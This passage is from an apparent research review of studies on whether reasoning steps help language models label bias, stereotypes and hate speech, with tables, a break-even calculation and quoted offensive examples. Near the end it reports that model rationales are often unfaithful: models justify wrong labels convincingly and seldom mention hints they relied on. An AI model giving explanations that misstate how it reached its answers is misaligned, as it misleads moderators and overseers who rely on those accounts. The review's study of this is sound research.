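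GPT-3.5 also wrote the contexts and explanations for the 32,582 examples in the main collection. Of the 567 explanations checked, at least two of three annotators considered 97% likely, and all three considered 84% likely. The annotators judged only whether an explanation was likely, so several different explanations of one statement could pass. Some explanations were poor. For the statement that there are a lot of "radfems" (radical feminists) in the USA, GPT-3.5 wrote that people who do not support radical feminism are wrong, which none of the three annotators accepted.

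Most datasets for bias classification contain only the text. To answer COBRA's questions about such a text, a model has to guess the speaker and the situation, and it then chooses a label as if the guess were true.

### When the model works out the steps itself

The clearest published example of a step-by-step prompt for stereotypes is the decision tree in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025). The paper introduces a test set of 1,850 sentences with five labels: stereotype, anti-stereotype (a generalisation that runs against what society expects, such as "Football players are weak"), bias, neutral with a social group, and neutral without one.

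Their prompt has eight steps, some of which overlap. The model checks whether the sentence mentions a social group. If it doesn't, the model looks for prejudice against a particular person or place and answers "bias" or "neutral" accordingly. If the sentence does mention a group, the model labels it "bias" when it expresses an opinion or concerns a single member. A sentence that makes no generalisation about the group is neutral. Finally, the model labels a generalisation a stereotype if society widely believes it, and an anti-stereotype if it contradicts a common belief.

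Shejole and Bhattacharyya compared this prompt with one that gave only definitions of the labels and another that added six labelled examples.

| Model | Macro-F1: definitions | Macro-F1: eight steps | Macro-F1: six examples | Stereotype F1: definitions | Stereotype F1: eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.470 | 0.483 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.530 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.285 | 0.381 | 0.402 | 0.254 | 0.451 |
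| Gemma 2 9B | 0.445 | 0.470 | 0.521 | 0.546 | 0.568 |

The steps raised every model's macro-F1 by 1 to 10 points, but six examples raised it more. The steps made Llama slightly worse at detecting stereotypes.

These gains are for structured steps over free reasoning, not over direct labelling, because the definitions prompt also told the model to write a reason before its answer. That prompt also appears to contain a slip. As printed, it describes a stereotype as a belief "prevalent in science", whereas the eight-step prompt has "prevalent in society". If the models received that wording, some of the improvement came from correcting the definition.

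The steps did not help Mistral identify anti-stereotypes, even though they follow the definitions of the five labels almost exactly. Its F1 on anti-stereotypes was 0.015 before and 0.010 after. Finding football players in a sentence is easy, but knowing whether society thinks they are weak takes social knowledge, and asking for that knowledge in a separate step doesn't supply it.

A much larger gain comes from a system that won a 2025 competition on gender bias in Chinese text. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to answer in three steps before labelling a sentence. The model first names the group and the attribute that the sentence gives it, such as women and lower average income. Next, it judges whether linking the two is biased. Finally, it decides whether the sentence agrees with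 the biased claim or opposes it, since a sentence can repeat a prejudice in order to reject it.

F1 for detecting bias was 0.87 with the reasoning and 0.72 without it. For sorting biased sentences into three types, the scores were 0.68 with reasoning and 0.59 without. The model followed different steps for sorting, considering each type in turn and justifying each decision.

The steps probably contributed less than these figures suggest. Both scores without reasoning match those of the study's ordinary fine-tuning baseline, which used only the competition's training data, while the full system also learned from an additional collection. If they come from the same run, the fair comparison is with the version of the full system that lacked the additional data, which scored 0.85 and 0.65. The gains then shrink to 13 and 6 points. The baseline also looks weak. Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.69 without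 fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on thousands of sentences added just three points, whereas in Shejole and Bhattacharyya's study it raised macro-F1 from below 0.5 to above 0.9. A 13-point gain is still large, but a better-trained baseline might have closed much of the gap.

Reasoning steps may help on some texts and hurt on others. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents FAID, a system that sorts comments by the information a reader needs to judge them. Some comments are "shallow", meaning their message is plain, some have a hidden target, and some depend on missing context. "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", for example, has a hidden target because it alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard. For comments with hidden targets, a large model (GPT-4 for English, DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese) first writes an explanation without being steered towards either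 verdict. Both the comment and the explanation then go to a small classifier.

The team also swapped the methods, using the one meant for hidden targets on shallow comments. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Hidden target: plain classifier | Hidden target: with explanation | Shallow: plain classifier | Shallow: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 66.6 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
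| LHd (English) | 60.4 | 81.2 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 69.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 72.4 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 87.7 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 77.4 |

The method with explanations gained 12 points on average for hidden targets and lost 9 for shallow comments. Unlike the other method, it also retrains the classifier several times on its own guesses about the test comments, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Still, the gain for hidden targets and loss for shallow comments appeared in all four datasets, which is hard to dismiss.

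Shallow comments can also benefit from reasoning. On three of the four datasets, the most accurate method for them was the one designed for missing context, in which a large model reasons with the help of a guide refined during training. FAID doesn't use that method on shallow comments because it takes seconds or longer per comment, while the plain classifier takes a few hundredths of a second.

Even with an explanation, the inferred meaning can be wrong. One Chinese comment said that a woman promoted so quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses", and FAID classified it as harmless. The comment names its target openly, so FAID's error was in the implied meaning.

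*Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection* (2025), a master's thesis by Gerritsen, tested whether asking about targets helps. Qwen2.5 7B sorted 860 tweets into explicit abuse, implicit abuse and no abuse. Macro-F1 was 0.47 with a plain request, 0.49 with a short explanation, and 0.52 when the explanation also had to consider whether the tweet was targeted. F1 for implicit abuse rose from 0.19 to 0.25. But the advantage disappeared once the prompt included labelled examples. With eight per class, the target prompt scored 0.47 and the plain one 0.50. Only 72 of the tweets were implicitly abusive, so a few of them could account for much of the difference. It is also unclear whether the model wrote its explanation before the label, because the prompt asked it to explain "why the text is classified" as it is.

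### When annotators supply the answers

An experiment can also give the model the correct target instead of asking for it. In *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (2023), Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues included information about the victim community in the input to GPT-3.5, text-davinci and Flan-T5, which improved results on average across three datasets. This is evidence that knowing the target helps, but a model that has to name the target itself may not benefit, since it may name the wrong one.

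Supplied targets can also reveal the label. In the Social Bias Frames data, workers recorded a target only for posts they considered potentially offensive. If a researcher copied that field into a prompt, "target: women" would mark a post as suspect and an empty field would mark it as harmless, so a model could score well without using the post's text. For a sound test, researchers therefore have to name groups for harmless posts too, such as "women" for a news item about women's football.

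Other work evaluates the model's explanation instead of its label. *Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2022) had language models explain why a text could be hateful, using a prompt that included the target group. Supplying the accurate target raised the BLEU score from 44.0 to 62.3. BLEU measures how many word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text, here a human-written explanation. A model that knows the target can copy its name into the explanation, which directly raises the overlap. Since the task was to explain possible hatefulness, the result doesn't show whether the model could distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones.

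### Training on targets and written reasons

Human annotations of targets and implied statements can also serve as training data. Yang and colleagues tested this in HARE on two datasets, Social Bias Frames and Implicit Hate. They fine-tuned five small models in four ways. The first version of each model learned to produce only the label, and the second learned to produce the label followed by the human-written target and implied statement. The third and fourth learned to produce the label followed by a rationale from GPT-3.5. For the third, GPT-3.5 explained the post freely. For the fourth, it received the human-written target and implied statement of each hateful post and explained how the post leads to them. The table gives F1 for the hateful class, averaged over the five models.

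| Training output | Social Bias Frames posts | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| Label, human target and implied statement | 84.2 | 71.5 |
| Label, free GPT-3.5 rationale | 85.7 | 73.9 |
| Label, GPT-3.5 rationale based on human answers | 85.7 | 74.7 |

The human annotations improved F1 by less than one point on average, compared with two to three and a half points for the generated rationales. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in the annotations. For example, the annotation "girls are not worthy of equal life" gives the conclusion of a joke about cigars and a burlap sack without explaining how the joke implies it. The rationales explain what the post compares and which history it alludes to.

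They also tested one model, trained on the Social Bias Frames posts, on two datasets it had not seen. F1 on HateXplain was 74.2 after training on labels alone, 74.5 with the human annotations and 78.9 with free rationales. On DynaHate, the corresponding scores were 67.4, 67.4 and 75.2. These larger differences suggest that the models trained on rationales had learned something that carried over to other datasets.

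Two other features of the training could explain part of the advantage. The annotations covered only hateful posts, while GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for harmless ones as well, so the models trained on rationales also learned why a post is acceptable. Each post came with four or eight different rationales, which made the training data more varied.

HARE is nonetheless weak evidence for asking a model to reason before it labels. Its trained models write the label first, so the rationale can't influence the label for that post. The benefit must come from how training on rationales changed the model's weights. In the same study, GPT-3.5, which wrote the rationales, did not clearly gain from reasoning first. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 73.5% on the Social Bias Frames posts and barely changed on Implicit Hate, from 73.6% to 74.0%.

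Although reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's own accuracy, it could still be a useful teacher because Yang and colleagues filtered its output. They kept a rationale only if GPT-3.5 reached the correct label with it, and otherwise trained on the label alone. This filter can't be used when a model labels new posts, because no one yet knows the correct label.

*HateCOT* (2024), the dataset of abusive texts with explanations mentioned earlier, relies even more on human answers. GPT-3.5 received the human label, along with the target or a human rationale where the source dataset had one, and wrote a paragraph reasoning from the post to that label. The researchers removed explanations with wrong or irrelevant facts. As in HARE, the training texts are therefore better than those a model would write about a new post without help.

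### How often the steps must be right

A short calculation shows why correct steps from annotators and steps that a model infers can have opposite effects. Suppose the model's steps are right with probability q. After correct steps it gives the right label with probability a, and after wrong steps with probability b. Its accuracy with structured steps is then

q × a + (1 − q) × b

If direct labelling is right with probability d, and a is greater than b, the steps improve accuracy only when

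q > (d − b) / (a − b)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let a = 0.90, b = 0.55 and d = 0.78. The break-even value of q is then (0.78 − 0.55) / (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.23 / 0.35, or about 0.66. If annotators supply correct steps, q is 1 and accuracy rises from 78% to 90%. If the model infers the steps itself and gets them right 80% of the time, accuracy is 83%. If it gets them right only 50% of the time, accuracy falls to 72.5%, which is worse than answering directly.

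Here q is the chance that all the steps are right. With three steps and independent errors, each step must be right about 87% of the time for q to reach 0.66, since 0.87³ ≈ 0.66. In practice the errors tend to occur together, because a model that picks the wrong target will usually get the implied meaning wrong too. The required accuracy per step is then between 66% and 87%. More questions generally make the condition harder to meet, which is a reason not to add COBRA's questions about power and reactions unless the label depends on them.

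The break-even value also depends on how hard the texts are. For plain insults, direct labelling might be right 95% of the time (d = 0.95), with a = 0.97 and b = 0.60. The steps would then have to be right about 95% of the time to match it. For veiled remarks, with d = 0.60, a = 0.85 and b = 0.50, they would have to be right only about 29% of the time. These numbers are invented as well, but they reproduce the pattern in FAID, where explanations helped with hidden targets and hurt on shallow comments. However, models also get the implied meaning wrong most often on veiled remarks, so the steps help on difficult texts only if the accuracy of direct labelling falls further than the accuracy of the steps. Researchers are now collecting texts to test this. Chen and Wang, in *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*, developed their prompting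 method with real messages that had evaded censorship and that annotators confirmed take a lot of inference to understand.

b need not be low, because a model can reach the right label after identifying the wrong target. One joke in Social Bias Frames is that white people own pets because they can't own people any more. Human annotators gave the implied meaning as "black people are inferior" and "black people should be slaves". GPT-3.5's rationale is that the joke stereotypes white people and makes light of slavery. Its label, "offensive", matches the human one, so this rationale would pass HARE's filter. The mismatch in targets matters if a platform counts attacks by target or tells users why it removed their posts, but not if it only needs the label.

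Researchers seldom measure q, which requires checking the steps separately from the label, as *HateXScore* (2026) does when it assesses whether an explanation identifies the correct target group. The reference answers for the steps are also uncertain. Sap and colleagues' annotators named exactly the same group in 80% of comparisons, so even a careful model will often differ from any one annotator.

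Labels can also be more accurate after correct steps even if the steps had no influence, because a model tends to get the steps right on easy texts, which it would have labelled correctly anyway. To test whether the steps influence the labels, researchers have to give the model correct and incorrect steps for the same texts and compare the labels.

### Correct and incorrect explanations given to people

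*BIASX* (2023) describes a similar experiment with human judges. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues had 454 crowdworkers act as content moderators and judge the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The team randomly assigned each worker to see no explanation, only the name of the target group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or an explanation by experts. For toxic posts, the full explanations named the target and the implied stereotype, as in Social Bias Frames. For harmless posts, they gave the reason the post was acceptable, for example that it used profanity without prejudice.

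Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the posts that only looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, probably because many of them were wrong. The next table shows how often the explanations and the moderators were correct, with their answers reduced to toxic or not toxic.

| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanation correct | Moderators correct with it | Moderators correct with expert explanation |
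|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

GPT-3.5 was least reliable on the posts where moderators most needed help. Its explanations could raise or lower moderators' accuracy. For a post with a veiled stereotype about transgender people, about 40% of moderators answered correctly without help, and about 60% did with GPT-3.5's explanation. For another toxic post, which GPT-3.5 explained as harmless, the share who answered correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%.

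The figures for subtly toxic posts also give a rough estimate of b, the accuracy after a wrong explanation. Assume that a correct explanation from GPT-3.5 is as useful as one from an expert, so that a = 0.641, and that the posts it explained wrongly were no harder than the others. Then 0.60 × 0.641 + 0.40 × b = 0.564, which gives b ≈ 0.45. By this estimate, moderators who read a wrong explanation did slightly worse than random guessing between toxic and harmless. The estimate is very uncertain because the group had only ten posts, of which GPT-3.5 misread four. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current one would probably explain more of these posts correctly. Wang, Hee and colleagues, in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, also raise the concern that model-written explanations may lead both users and moderators to wrong judgements.

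Naming only the target group did not help the moderators. Their median time per post rose from 10.6 to 14.6 seconds, almost as much as with a full explanation, although they had only a word or two more to read. Of these moderators, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who received full explanations. They knew whom a post might harm but still had to work out the implied meaning.

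## Does the written reasoning decide the label?

The break-even calculation for structured steps assumed that a model is more likely to give a wrong label when its steps are wrong. But a model might lean towards a label as soon as it has read the text, and then write reasoning that fits. Experiments so far show that changing the reasoning can change a model's answer, mostly on questions that are hard for the model. But larger models tend to keep to their own judgments about emotions and morals, whatever reasoning the prompt shows them. Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than bias classification.

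A model can favour a label before it starts reasoning even if its final label depends heavily on that reasoning. In the new-hire example, with the same invented numbers, "yes" has probability 0.9 after reasoning that links age to printing, and 0.1 after reasoning that the man prefers paper. If the model favours "no" from the start and therefore writes about the man's preference 90% of the time instead of 30%, it answers "yes" in only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of runs, compared with 66% before. Swapping the reasoning would usually change the label, even though asking for reasoning would mostly have confirmed the label the model already favoured. Altering the reasoning and looking for an early leaning are therefore separate tests.

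### Explaining before or after the label

The simplest test is to change whether the model writes its reasons before or after the label. Reasons written after the label can't affect it, so if reasons help, accuracy should be higher when they come first. In two studies that tried both orders, accuracy was slightly lower with reasons first on the tasks in the table below.

| Task and model | No explanation | Label, then explanation | Explanation, then label |
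|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ChatGPT | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Personal attacks, GPT-4 | 77.7% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Personal attacks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |

The film-review figures come from an early experiment. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from reviews as positive or negative. The explanation was a score between −1 and 1 for every word and punctuation mark, which is a poor way to express an argument. One reviewer remarked that it is never a good sign when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8 and "coma" −0.7, and its scores for the sentence add up to 2.3, which is clearly positive. It then correctly labelled the sentence negative, so in this case the label evidently did not come from adding up the scores.

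The gap between the two orders is three sentences out of 100, which could easily be chance. The drop from 92% to 88% could also be chance. If the drop is real, the explanation can't have caused it, because ChatGPT had already given the label. The cause would have to be the longer and more complicated prompt.

Identifying personal attacks is closer to bias classification. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini to label 300 comments from Wikipedia discussions and quote the passages that supported their labels. GPT-4 scored 4.7 points lower when it quoted first, a difference of 14 comments that was not statistically significant. On the four other datasets, which covered reading comprehension and scientific or medical claims, labelling first gave GPT-4 significantly higher scores on three and a lower score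 on one, though that last difference was not significant. Gemini showed no significant difference on any dataset.

Choosing a quotation is a narrower task than reasoning. A model that quotes "she really knows how to talk to male bosses" has found the relevant words but hasn't worked out what they imply. The experiment therefore shows that picking out evidence first doesn't help much, but it doesn't test whether working out an implied meaning first would. The examples in the prompts also complicate the comparison with giving no explanation, because they included evidence that human annotators had highlighted. GPT-4's small gain from labelling and then explaining may come from those highlights.

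Just asking for an explanation can change the labels. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had three models label 3,480 social media comments as toxic or not, using 16 versions of the prompt, half of which included a request for an explanation. Their software discarded everything after the word "explanation", which suggests that the models usually gave the label first.

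| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.7% | 81.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 32.3% | 23.2% |

Asking for an explanation made almost no difference to ChatGPT's toxicity labels and little to PaLM 2's. The share of comments Falcon-7B called toxic rose from 78.4% to 91.6%, although crowdworkers had judged only 17% toxic. Falcon-7B did far worse at this task than a program that never flagged anything, which would have agreed with the crowdworkers 83% of the time. On film reviews, though, ChatGPT's labels changed substantially. When Atreja and colleagues asked it to explain its ratings, the share it rated neutral rose from 20% to 54%.

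A comparison of direct labelling with reasoning first therefore needs a third condition, in which the model gives the label and then explains it. If accuracy falls from 80% with direct labelling to 75% in both conditions that ask for reasons, the request for reasons is the more likely cause. If accuracy falls only when the reasons come first, the reasons themselves probably caused the drop. Few of the prompt comparisons on hate speech and partisan news included this third condition.

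### Shuffling the reasoning in the examples

Another way to look for an early leaning is to give the model nonsensical reasoning and see whether its labels change. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) did this with six models and two datasets of subjective labels. One dataset covered emotions such as anger or joy, and the other covered moral values such as care, loyalty or purity. A text could have several labels.

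1. The team wrote a prompt with 15 example texts. Each came with its human labels and an expert's reasoning from the text to those labels. The model then wrote reasoning and labels for 100 new texts from the same dataset.
2. They shuffled the reasoning among the examples, so that a post about a football match might come with reasoning about a funeral, and ran the model on the same 100 texts.
3. They repeated this with only the labels shuffled, and again with both the labels and the reasoning shuffled independently.
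4. They also ran the intact examples with reasoning by a second expert, to see how much the answers vary between two sensible explanations.
5. They measured how closely the answers from the first prompt matched the answers from each of the others, and how closely they matched the human labels.

One of their measures divides the number of labels that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the model answers "anger" and "sadness" with both the intact and the shuffled examples, and the human labels are "sadness" and "surprise". The overlap is 2/2 = 1 between the model's two answers and 1/3 between either answer and the human labels.

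Chochlakis and colleagues shuffled the reasoning in the prompt's examples so that it no longer made sense. If a model had learned how to reason about emotions from the examples, this should have changed its answers substantially. It did in the less capable models. In the larger ones, including Llama 3 and the GPT models, the original answers were closer to the answers from the shuffled prompts than to the human labels. The researchers conclude that these larger models have fixed ways of reasoning, which the prompt's format triggers regardless of what the examples contain.

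That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Annotators disagree about emotions and morals, which makes their labels hard to match, so a model's answers can match each other better than they match the labels even if the model learned a good deal from the examples. Swapping one expert's reasoning for the other's gives a fairer baseline. Shuffling only the labels changed the answers about as much as that swap did, which is better evidence that the models learned little from the example labels. With 100 texts per dataset, though, only large differences are reliable.

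The two experts also read some of the models' reasoning. They judged whether it was plausible and relevant to the text, and then whether the labels followed from it.

| Model and examples | Task | Reasoning reasonable | Labels follow from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, intact | Morals | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, intact | Emotions | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini, shuffled | Morals | 81% | 48% |
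| GPT-4o mini, shuffled | Emotions | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B, intact | Morals | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B, intact | Emotions | 90% | 98% |

When given examples in which nothing matched, GPT-4o mini still mostly wrote reasoning that experts judged to be sensible for the text it was classifying. The experts applied a lenient standard, accepting reasoning that took a sarcastic post at face value. They also noticed that the models routinely missed sarcasm.

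The 48% for moral labels is the most interesting number in the table. With shuffled examples, about half of GPT-4o mini's moral labels no longer followed from the reasoning it had just written. The model may have copied this mismatch from the examples, which would mean it did not ignore them. But if its labels stayed close to the original ones, many of them must have come from something other than the written reasoning, most likely a judgement formed directly from the text. The evidence for this is indirect, because most texts in the moral dataset have few labels, so two sets of answers can look alike just because both leave out the same labels.

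The experiment changed the reasoning in the examples but let the models write their own reasoning about each new text, so it can't show whether a model's own reasoning affects its label. It does suggest that a platform with an unusual definition of hate speech may struggle to teach that definition to a large model with a few worked examples. A platform can check this easily by shuffling the reasoning in its examples. If the labels barely change when that reasoning is nonsense, the examples are not teaching the definition.

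### Corrupting a step of the model's own reasoning

A direct test has to change the reasoning the model writes for the question at hand. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The error might be a changed number in a calculation or, in a multiple-choice question, a confident assertion that a wrong option is right. A model can ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three small models ended with a wrong answer.

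| Questions | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy before the test | Gemma 2 9B: wrong after the error | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong after the error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: wrong after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the kinds of question they found harder. This also held among the exam questions, which all have the same four-choice format: Gemma ended up wrong 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time on a set of global facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, followed far fewer errors. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its own steps.

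The original scoring's figure of 44% for hard puzzles is probably too high. Two people reread a random sample of Gemma's continuations and counted 24% as following the error on the puzzles, 15% on the exam questions and none on school maths. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are smaller.

Jia and Mu's test does not establish that the reasoning on easy questions is "decorative", as they call it. A model that ignores one wrong number may still need the rest of the reasoning, because it has the correct steps before the error and can redo the calculation in the steps after it. This may explain why the result seems to clash with the experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which replacing all the reasoning on maths problems with dots removed its benefit.

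None of these tasks involves labelling bias. The closest is a set of questions about sarcasm, on which Gemma answered wrongly after 16.2% of the errors in the reasoning, the lowest rate in the hard set. It may have recognised the sarcasm well enough to answer correctly despite a false step. If bias labels follow the same pattern, a model would label an obvious slur the same way whatever the reasoning contained, and a wrong step would mostly affect its labels for veiled remarks.

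The pattern may not carry over. A model can notice a wrong number in a sum because it conflicts with the rest of the sum. A wrong step about a joke, such as "the author means this affectionately", need not conflict with anything in the text, so a model might follow it more readily than an arithmetic error. On the other hand, safety training may make a model so likely to flag certain words that no single step would change the label.

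The same method could settle this for bias labels. For the sentence about the new hire, a researcher would let the model reason, replace the step "this implies that people of 58 can't use email" with "this reports that the man likes paper", and have it continue. Doing this for several hundred texts, in both directions, would measure how far the implied meaning decides the label. It would also estimate b in the break-even calculation, which is the accuracy after wrong steps. Jia and Mu's results give a rough equivalent for other tasks. On questions Gemma had answered correctly, it was still right after an inserted error about 96% of the time in maths, 78% on exam questions and 59% on hard puzzles. A model's own mistakes may do more harm than inserted ones, because the model may be less likely to correct errors it produced itself.

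### Stereotypes and party associations in the reasoning

When reasoning does affect the label, it can introduce the model's own prejudices and assumptions. The reasoning draws on what the model learned in training, including the associations people make between groups and traits and between topics and political parties.

The Media Bias Detector is an online tool that uses GPT-4o to rate articles from ten mainstream news outlets and shows how their coverage differs. In *Media Bias Detector* (2025), Wang, Haider and colleagues, who built the tool, asked GPT-4o to explain its ratings of political lean. It associated climate change and women's healthcare with the Democrats, and immigration and crime with the Republicans, whatever the article argued. GPT-4o could therefore rate an article against emission limits as leaning Democratic because of its subject. The team observed this pattern but did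 not count how often it occurred.

The tool's definition of lean may be partly responsible. It defines lean as how far an article aligns with the viewpoints, policies or "concerns" of either party. Climate change is a Democratic concern, so a model that rates an article by its topic is arguably following the definition. The explanations also don't show that reasoning caused GPT-4o to rate articles by topic. It may do this even when it gives no reasons, and the request for an explanation may only have revealed it. The explanations are still useful, because a developer who sees the model rating topics instead of arguments can change the prompt. Wang and colleagues also consider the differences between ratings of articles about the same event more trustworthy than any single rating, since the topic shifts all of those ratings equally.

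Studies of stereotype questions show more directly how reasoning can lead a model into prejudice. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT-3 models questions with too little information to answer. One question describes a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families and asks which of them has more than one wife. When asked directly, the model correctly chose "not enough info". When asked to think step by step, it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and Hinduism does not, and from this claim about the two groups it concluded that the Mormon man had more than one wife.

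Across three stereotype benchmarks, step-by-step prompts cut the share of unbiased answers by 8.8 points on average. The middle model of the three lost the most, about 18 points. The newest model improved on three of six comparisons, got worse on two and did not change on one, for an average gain of about two points. All three models date from 2022 or earlier, so the overall average is weak evidence about current models.

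Later models show no consistent effect either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five open models similar questions about gender from four benchmarks. The right answer was always that there wasn't enough information. The table shows how often the models chose that answer in some of the cases where reasoning made the most difference.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
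|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BBQ | 43.2% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | BBQ | 64.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | StereoSet | 78.4% | 69.0% |
| QwQ, a reasoning model | SocioEconomicQA | 85.1% | 68.1% |

The team also classified about 27,000 pieces of reasoning, using small classifiers trained on 257 that they had annotated by hand. The share of logically coherent reasoning was about the same whether the model ended with a biased answer or the correct one. Some biased answers followed from a biased premise, as with the Mormon man. Others contradicted the reasoning before them or came from the wording of the question. For example, a model asked which sentence was "most accurate" might reject one for its grammar. Correct answers did come with an explicit acknowledgement that the information was insufficient. A prompt that tells the model to be logical would therefore do little to reduce bias, but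 one that asks "does the text give enough information to decide?" might help.

All these models were answering questions, and stereotypes play a different part when a model labels text. To recognise a remark about a Mormon man's wives as a stereotype, the model has to know that people associate Mormons with polygamy, the same association that spoils its answer to the question. This becomes a problem if the model treats the association as a fact and writes that the remark is accurate and therefore unprejudiced. Scores on stereotype questions don't measure how often models do this when labelling.

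### Using rationales to check labels

Elbakian and Carton defend rationales on the grounds that they may help a person check the label even if they don't decide it. They accept that a rationale need not be faithful, that is, it need not describe how the model reached its label. Its usefulness to a moderator reviewing decisions depends on whether a bad rationale is a sign of a bad label.

They illustrate this with an invented comment that uses a swear word to praise the barbecue at a new restaurant. A model removes the comment and explains that it contains the word, "which is a personal attack". A moderator who reads only the explanation has no reason to object. If the model has to quote its evidence instead, the moderator sees the phrase about barbecue and overturns the decision at once.

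Their results on the Wikipedia comments look like strong support. They used an F1 score to measure how much the passages the models quoted overlapped with those annotators had highlighted. GPT-4 scored 0.85 when its label was right and 0.15 when it was wrong, and Gemini scored 0.82 and 0.16.

Much of this gap probably arises because the annotators highlighted evidence only in comments they considered attacks. If GPT-4 flags a harmless comment and quotes a phrase from it, there is no highlighted passage to match, so the overlap is poor whatever it quotes. When GPT-4's label was wrong, its quotations had a precision of 0.18 but a recall of 0.92, which fits this explanation if most of the errors were false alarms and the scoring treats recall as perfect when there is nothing to find. A low overlap score would then mostly reflect the wrong label.

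The reading comprehension dataset gives a cleaner test because annotators marked relevant sentences for both true and false answers. GPT-4's overlap was 0.71 for correct answers and 0.59 for incorrect ones, while Gemini's was 0.67 for both. Poor evidence was at best a weak sign of a wrong answer, and a moderator would also have to judge the evidence without highlighted passages to compare it with.

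Short written reasons are harder to check than quotations. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models sort Bangla comments into five kinds of hateful content or "not hateful". Each model then received the comment with its own label and wrote three reasons of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). The label was already in the prompt, so these reasons can only have been justifications. On BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, most models' reasons scored above 94% when compared with those of human annotators, even for models that were poor at choosing labels. GPT-4o mini, for instance, had an F1 of only 42% when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician.

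Hasan and colleagues take this to mean that a model can justify a wrong label convincingly. The scores are also a reason to doubt the measure. The human reasons explain the human label, so a model that chose a different label should have given different reasons and scored lower. If reasons for "violence" and reasons for "not hateful" both score above 94%, the measure mainly detects that two short Bangla texts discuss the same comment, and it is no use for finding wrong labels. The team acknowledges that such scores tend to bunch near the top.

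A justification can also leave out a factor that influenced the label. Hasan and colleagues found a 31% mismatch between GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels when prompted as a "journalist" and as "not a journalist". A justification that cites only the comment's wording would omit the effect of that identity. Jia and Mu cite earlier research in which reasoning models mentioned a hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on one. To find out whether irrelevant details affect the labels, an auditor should change those details and run the model again, since the rationale is unlikely to mention them.

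Checking whether the label follows from the reasoning is more promising. Experts in Chochlakis and colleagues' study found that it did in 87% to 98% of cases when the examples were intact, so a moderation team could send the few mismatches to a person. This check would miss cases where the reasoning and the label are both wrong, as when a model takes a sarcastic post literally and labels it harmless.

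Reviewers can't catch these errors by checking quotations either, because the dispute is about what the words mean. For the sentence about the new hire, the relevant quotation is the whole sentence. If a rationale states "this implies that people of 58 can't use email", a reviewer can accept or reject that specific claim, whether or not it produced the label. But the claim may also sway the reviewer, as GPT-3.5's wrong explanation of one toxic post did in the moderation experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Reviewers would be less likely to be swayed if they recorded their own judgement before reading the model's. The Media Bias Detector's annotators instead read GPT-4o's output and then judge whether it is sound, which makes it harder to tell whether they agreed independently or were persuaded.

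## When reasoning helps: task, model and length

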